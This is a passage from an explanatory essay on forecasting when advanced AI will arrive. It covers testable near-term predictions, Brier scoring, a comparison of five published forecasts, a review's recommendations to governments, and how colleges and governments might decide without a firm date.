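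These adjustments are guesses, but the forecasters published them alongside the model's output. A reader who trusts the model more than Halstead does can go back to 70%.

### Predictions for the next year

Forecasters can test a forecast for 2030 before that year arrives. The forecaster discussed earlier expects AI to be able to do all office work by the end of 2030, after 12 doublings of task length at four months each. Her method implies three doublings in 2027, so by the end of that year AI should complete tasks eight times as long as it does now. If each doubling takes seven months, the slow end of her range, the tasks will be only 3.3 times as long. She could publish a 65% probability that task length will grow at least sixfold in 2027.

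That prediction tests her doubling time but not her assumption that 12 doublings are enough. To test that assumption, she needs a prediction about office work. If she thinks an AI with eight times the task length could close a small company's monthly accounts, she can predict that accountants in a blind test will accept at least 95 of 100 sets of accounts that it prepares. If task length grows eightfold but the accountants reject half of them, she should suspect that 12 doublings are too few.

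She also has to decide in advance which measurement counts, who will judge the result, and what happens if the measurement changes. METR enlarged its task suite twice in 2026, so if she makes a prediction about "METR's time horizon", she should specify which version of the suite she means.

The AI Futures Project had a related problem when it graded *AI 2027* again in August. The scenario's largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which the forecasters had chosen to measure with a particular survey. The survey showed no increase, but AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. Perhaps they should have, but forecasters who replace a measure after seeing the result can explain away almost any error, so they should use the old measure for this round and the better one for the next.

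The forecaster should also report how far each input moves her date:

| What she changes | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, from three to seven months | End of 2029 | End of 2033 |
| Number of doublings, from nine to 15 | End of 2029 | End of 2031 |
| Both | March 2029 | September 2035 |

If she varied only one input at a time, she would get no date after 2033. Even the last row keeps her model's structure fixed, and changing the structure can matter as much as changing the inputs. The rebuilt model in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model did.

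### What a single score can show

In November the AI Futures Project gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If it doesn't arrive by then, a forecast of 65% gets a Brier score of 0.65² ≈ 0.42 and a forecast of 35% gets 0.35² ≈ 0.12, where lower is better. If it does arrive, the 65% forecast gets 0.12 and the 35% forecast gets 0.42.

A score on one event can't distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one. Suppose each of a series of independent events has a 65% chance of happening, and Ann forecasts 65% for each while Ben forecasts 35%. Ann is the better forecaster, but Ben will beat her on any one event 35% of the time. He has about a 15% chance of being ahead after 11 events, and about 6% after 25. If Ben had said 60% instead of 35%, Ann would need about a thousand events to have a 95% chance of beating him.

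Nobody can collect 25 independent outcomes about the end of human work, so forecasters have to build their track records on nearer events. Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which would show whose forecasts deserve more weight. In Jacob Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts, for example, the superforecasters he commissioned underestimated progress the most and still did in the second year, by which time machine learning researchers had become better calibrated. But Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to turn a short-range record into a weight for long-range forecasts.

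### Five published forecasts compared

| Forecast | Event | Evidence | Rule from evidence to date | Uncertainty | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, February 2026 | AI can do "most" professional tasks; "most" undefined | Software engineers use AI to write most of their code | None | 12 to 18 months, with no probability | None |
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | AI is progressing very fast | None | None | None |
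| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | HLMI and full automation of labour, both defined and including physical work | Researchers' answers, with no reasons required | Published for combining the answers, but not for each person's answer | Probabilities for a range of years | No major disruption to science (HLMI only) |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work, defined in detail | Panelists' answers and reasons | Median of the answers, with no common rule behind them | 80% chance before 2100, and a median date if it comes by then | Dates assume AGI arrives before 2100 |
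| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI, defined except for "virtually all" | METR's partly redacted report, staff surveys and other data | Several extrapolations and a model, followed by judgment | 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

The rule column has the most gaps. Only the AI Futures Project has published a rule for getting from evidence about AI to a date, and its forecast covers AI research and white-collar work. The AI Impacts survey is the only one that also covers physical work, but it doesn't record how each researcher reached a date.

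### What the RAND review recommends

AGI forecasters rely on fewer models than forecasters in most other fields. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasting with climate modelling, in which large communities have spent decades testing and replacing one another's models. Small teams or individuals built the most influential AGI models, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce their results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. Individual critics have done some of this, as the blogger titotal did with the model behind *AI 2027*. Titotal found mistakes, which is a good reason to pay people to look for more.

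In their review, Sarma and colleagues also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. Two cases illustrate the concern. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta submitted a specially tuned model to a public leaderboard that differed substantially from the version it released. Forecasts that extrapolate such scores may reflect tuning as well as progress.

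Their own report doesn't fully meet that standard. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text, while researchers set its direction and checked and revised it. The researchers found and corrected invented citations, outdated facts and confused concepts, and each co-author checked every reference. They noticed no systematic bias, but some errors remain. The report repeats Armstrong and Sotala's claim that experts' predictions about AI look like those of non-experts, a claim based on a misread spreadsheet. It also attributes Müller and Bostrom's looser definition of HLMI to the survey by Grace and colleagues. These errors don't undermine the report's advice, but its figures are worth checking against the original sources.

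Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a range of scenarios instead of planning around one date. They think governments should treat the early arrival of AGI as military planners treat a crisis over Taiwan, preparing for it without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend starting with measures that would be useful on any timeline, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. For measures that make sense only on a short or a long timeline, they want governments to state that assumption and say what would make them reconsider it.

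One proposed trigger for reconsidering is AI "substantially" automating more than half of AI research. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of measured model research and development in August 2026, and by November it was at least collaborating on more than 90%. Depending on what "substantially" means, the company was either well short of the trigger or far past it. Elsewhere the review warns against automatic tripwires, because people will dispute what a threshold means once AI reaches it. That is a good reason for governments to define their triggers carefully, since vague ones would let them put off a decision indefinitely.

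### Can people decide without a date?

Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) argues that business leaders should stop treating AI disruption as a future event. It estimates that even if AI stopped improving today, institutions and labour markets would take more than a decade to absorb the systems already in use. A company can therefore start reorganising its records or training its staff now, whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2060.

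This is persuasive for decisions that would be the same on every timeline, but many decisions depend on the timeline. Suppose a college can open a new accountancy school in 2030 and needs ten years of student fees to recover the cost. It needs to know how likely AI is to stop students enrolling before 2040. Whether AI will replace accountants in 2050 or 2090 doesn't matter to the college, because either date leaves enough time. It may open the school if it thinks the chance of losing its students before 2040 is 5%, but probably shouldn't if it thinks the chance is 60%.

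The order of preparations also depends on timing. A government that can afford only one large programme at a time might begin with emergency income support if it expects mass unemployment within five years, and with school reform if it expects it in about thirty. Preparing for both at once would be safer but would take money from other programmes. Sarma and colleagues note that the danger of early AGI can be used to justify almost any level of spending, while what a government gives up to pay for it is hard to see.

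One alternative is to wait for measurable job losses before acting. Sarma and colleagues think this can work for labour policy if governments build the capacity to respond beforehand, which can take years. The risk of waiting depends on how fast AI adoption spreads. Suppose a government starts building a support system when AI does 5% of all work, and needs four years to finish it. If the odds of AI doing a given piece of work grow at the recent rate of AI adoption among US firms (*r* = 0.5), AI will be doing about 28% of the work when the system is ready. If the odds grow four times as fast, it will be doing more than 99%.
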